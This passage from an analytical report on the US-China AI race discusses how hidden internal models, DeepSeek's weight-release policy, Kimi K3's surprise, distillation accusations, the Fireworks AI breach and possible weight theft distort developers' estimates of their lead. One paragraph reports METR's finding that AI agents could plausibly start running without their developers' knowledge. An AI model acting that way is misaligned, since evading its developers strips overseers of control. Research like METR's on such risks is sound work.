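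These differences are large for a developer deciding how much time to spend on safety. Under the public-information rule with enmity at 0.8, a leader would spend 10 months on precautions if it believed CAISI's main estimate and 2.5 months if it believed the one based on DeepSeek's benchmarks.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Frontier companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic, for example, made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

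Public comparisons measure the time between releases. The true lead is that gap plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the rival held back its own. Suppose the public gap is eight months. If the leader waited six weeks before its release and the rival did not wait at all, the true lead is nine and a half months. If the leader released at once and the rival waited six months, the true lead is two months.

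A few outsiders see unreleased models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR studied whether AI agents could start running without their developers' knowledge and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale. It did not try to establish which company was ahead. All four companies are also American, so the exercise gave them no information about Chinese rivals.

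Chinese developers may start to hold back more of their work. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy under which the approval a model needs depends on how it compares with its rivals (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). If a model is weaker than the best open one, DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. A model that matches the best open one also needs a further risk analysis and a committee's approval. For a model that matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must also show a sufficient margin of safety. DeepSeek would therefore be most likely to withhold the weights of a model that had caught up with the Americans. Rivals could still test such a model if DeepSeek offered it online, but if it did not, DeepSeek would still appear to be behind after it had caught up.

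### Two surprises

DeepSeek had already surprised the industry in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's at what seemed to be a fraction of the cost. Many Americans had assumed that a lack of advanced chips would keep Chinese developers well behind. US technology shares fell sharply, President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. A leader in the race models would also speed up if it learned that its lead was smaller than it had thought, but releasing a finished model early does not necessarily mean taking fewer precautions.

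There is still dispute over how much R1 revealed about DeepSeek's own abilities. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model it built R1 on, cost $5.6 million. In September 2026 three US security agencies called that figure misleading because it left out the value of data taken from American models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies said that this data had helped to train V3 and R1. But except for some versions of GPT-4, every American model they listed came out after R1 and so could have contributed only to later versions.

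The second surprise came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the "conventional wisdom" until then was that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, in a report quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and K3 beat both in a test of building web pages. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Within a week, Trump threatened to block US access to Chinese models and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

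The same week, British and American government testers published a less alarming result. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of exploiting 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The tests were few and covered only hacking, but in August, after K3's release, the Institute for Progress estimated the overall American lead at about eight months.

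Both pictures of K3 may be right, since an AI model can match its rivals in web design and be far behind them in hacking. Race models assume a single capability that decides the race. If that capability is the ability to automate AI research, neither web design nor hacking measures it directly.

### What has been copied

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's complete model weights. The publicly known cases involve other things.

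The largest cases involve distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The US agencies' September advisory accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alone allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train K3 and its predecessor K2. The companies allegedly took the models' answers, not their weights, and the advisory describes traces of this, such as clusters of accounts with similar payment details and up to millions of queries on a single topic. Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told DW that K3 owed a great deal of its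 success to talent, infrastructure and money.

The agencies also advised developers to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, for example by reducing the depth of the model's reasoning. A rival that took these answers for the model's best would underrate the leader. This tactic may work less well now that the advice is public, and SecureWorld points out that honest heavy users may start to wonder whether they are getting degraded answers.

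The closest case to weight theft is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, it said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, as 林 (2026) reports in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks corrected this, saying the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the attackers as criminals seeking money.

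These were customers' unfinished models, not a frontier system, so the breach probably didn't change anyone's place in the race. But Fireworks knew from the first day that it had an intruder and was looking for the damage, which a company unaware of a breach would not have done, and it still took almost five weeks to establish that model weights were involved.

### Why theft misleads more than ordinary secrecy

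A developer that knows its rivals have unreleased models can account for them when estimating how advanced those rivals are. It has seen how long rivals usually wait before releasing a model, and it can correct its estimate after each new release. For example, the release of K3 overturned a common belief about the gap between developers within days.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state which stole a model would usually make no money by selling public access to it, because it could not match the original developer's prices. It would gain more by using the model privately, for example in its own AI research. The state's own released models would then still trail by seven or eight months, and every published estimate would still show the original developer with a lead it no longer had.

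Agreement between those estimates could give the owner false confidence that it is safe. Epoch AI and CAISI use different tests, but both test released models. If each would report the same gap whether or not a theft had occurred, their reports are not evidence about theft, and an owner that put the chance of theft at 10% before reading them should still put it at 10% afterward.

Widespread distillation also makes theft harder to recognize, because it offers another explanation when a thief releases a model that closely resembles the owner's. If nobody distilled, the resemblance might be as strong a clue as the one in the earlier example, which raised a 10% suspicion to 53%. If distillation is common enough to make the resemblance only twice as likely after a theft as without one, the suspicion rises to just 18%. The owner might then reasonably blame distillation and go on believing that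 its unreleased models are safe.

### Which assumptions fit

Developers know their own models well and can test many of their rivals', so the no-information condition does not describe this race. For released models, the race is close to the public-information condition, with an error of several months. For unreleased models, it is closer to the private-information condition, because each developer knows what it has in-house and must guess what its rivals have. Neither condition allows for the disagreement over the size of the gap. The standard models require developers to start from the same odds, but developers who trust different benchmarks do not, and at least some of them must be wrong.

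The false-lead calculation also assumed that the thief knows what its victim believes, which now looks realistic. A thief can read published estimates of the gap and learn about some of its victim's precautions from the news, as when Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run until January became public. The thief would know roughly how much time it had, but not whether the victim had privately begun to doubt its lead.

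How decisive a lead would be is harder to judge. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers the small advantage of the best models is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more, which suggests that a modest lead does little to decide who wins the commercial market. But CFR notes that American developers are using AI to speed up work on their next models, and that the gap may be widening as a result. If leads grow in this way, being a few months ahead could matter a great deal.

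Misjudging m, which sets how much a lead improves the odds of winning, can matter as much as misjudging the gap. If both sides took equal precautions, and full precautions took 30 months as before, a leader eight months ahead would win 79% of the time at m = 5 and 94% at m = 10. A leader only four months ahead would also win 79% of the time at m = 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that whether public information is riskier than private information also depends on m. Nobody has measured m for AI.
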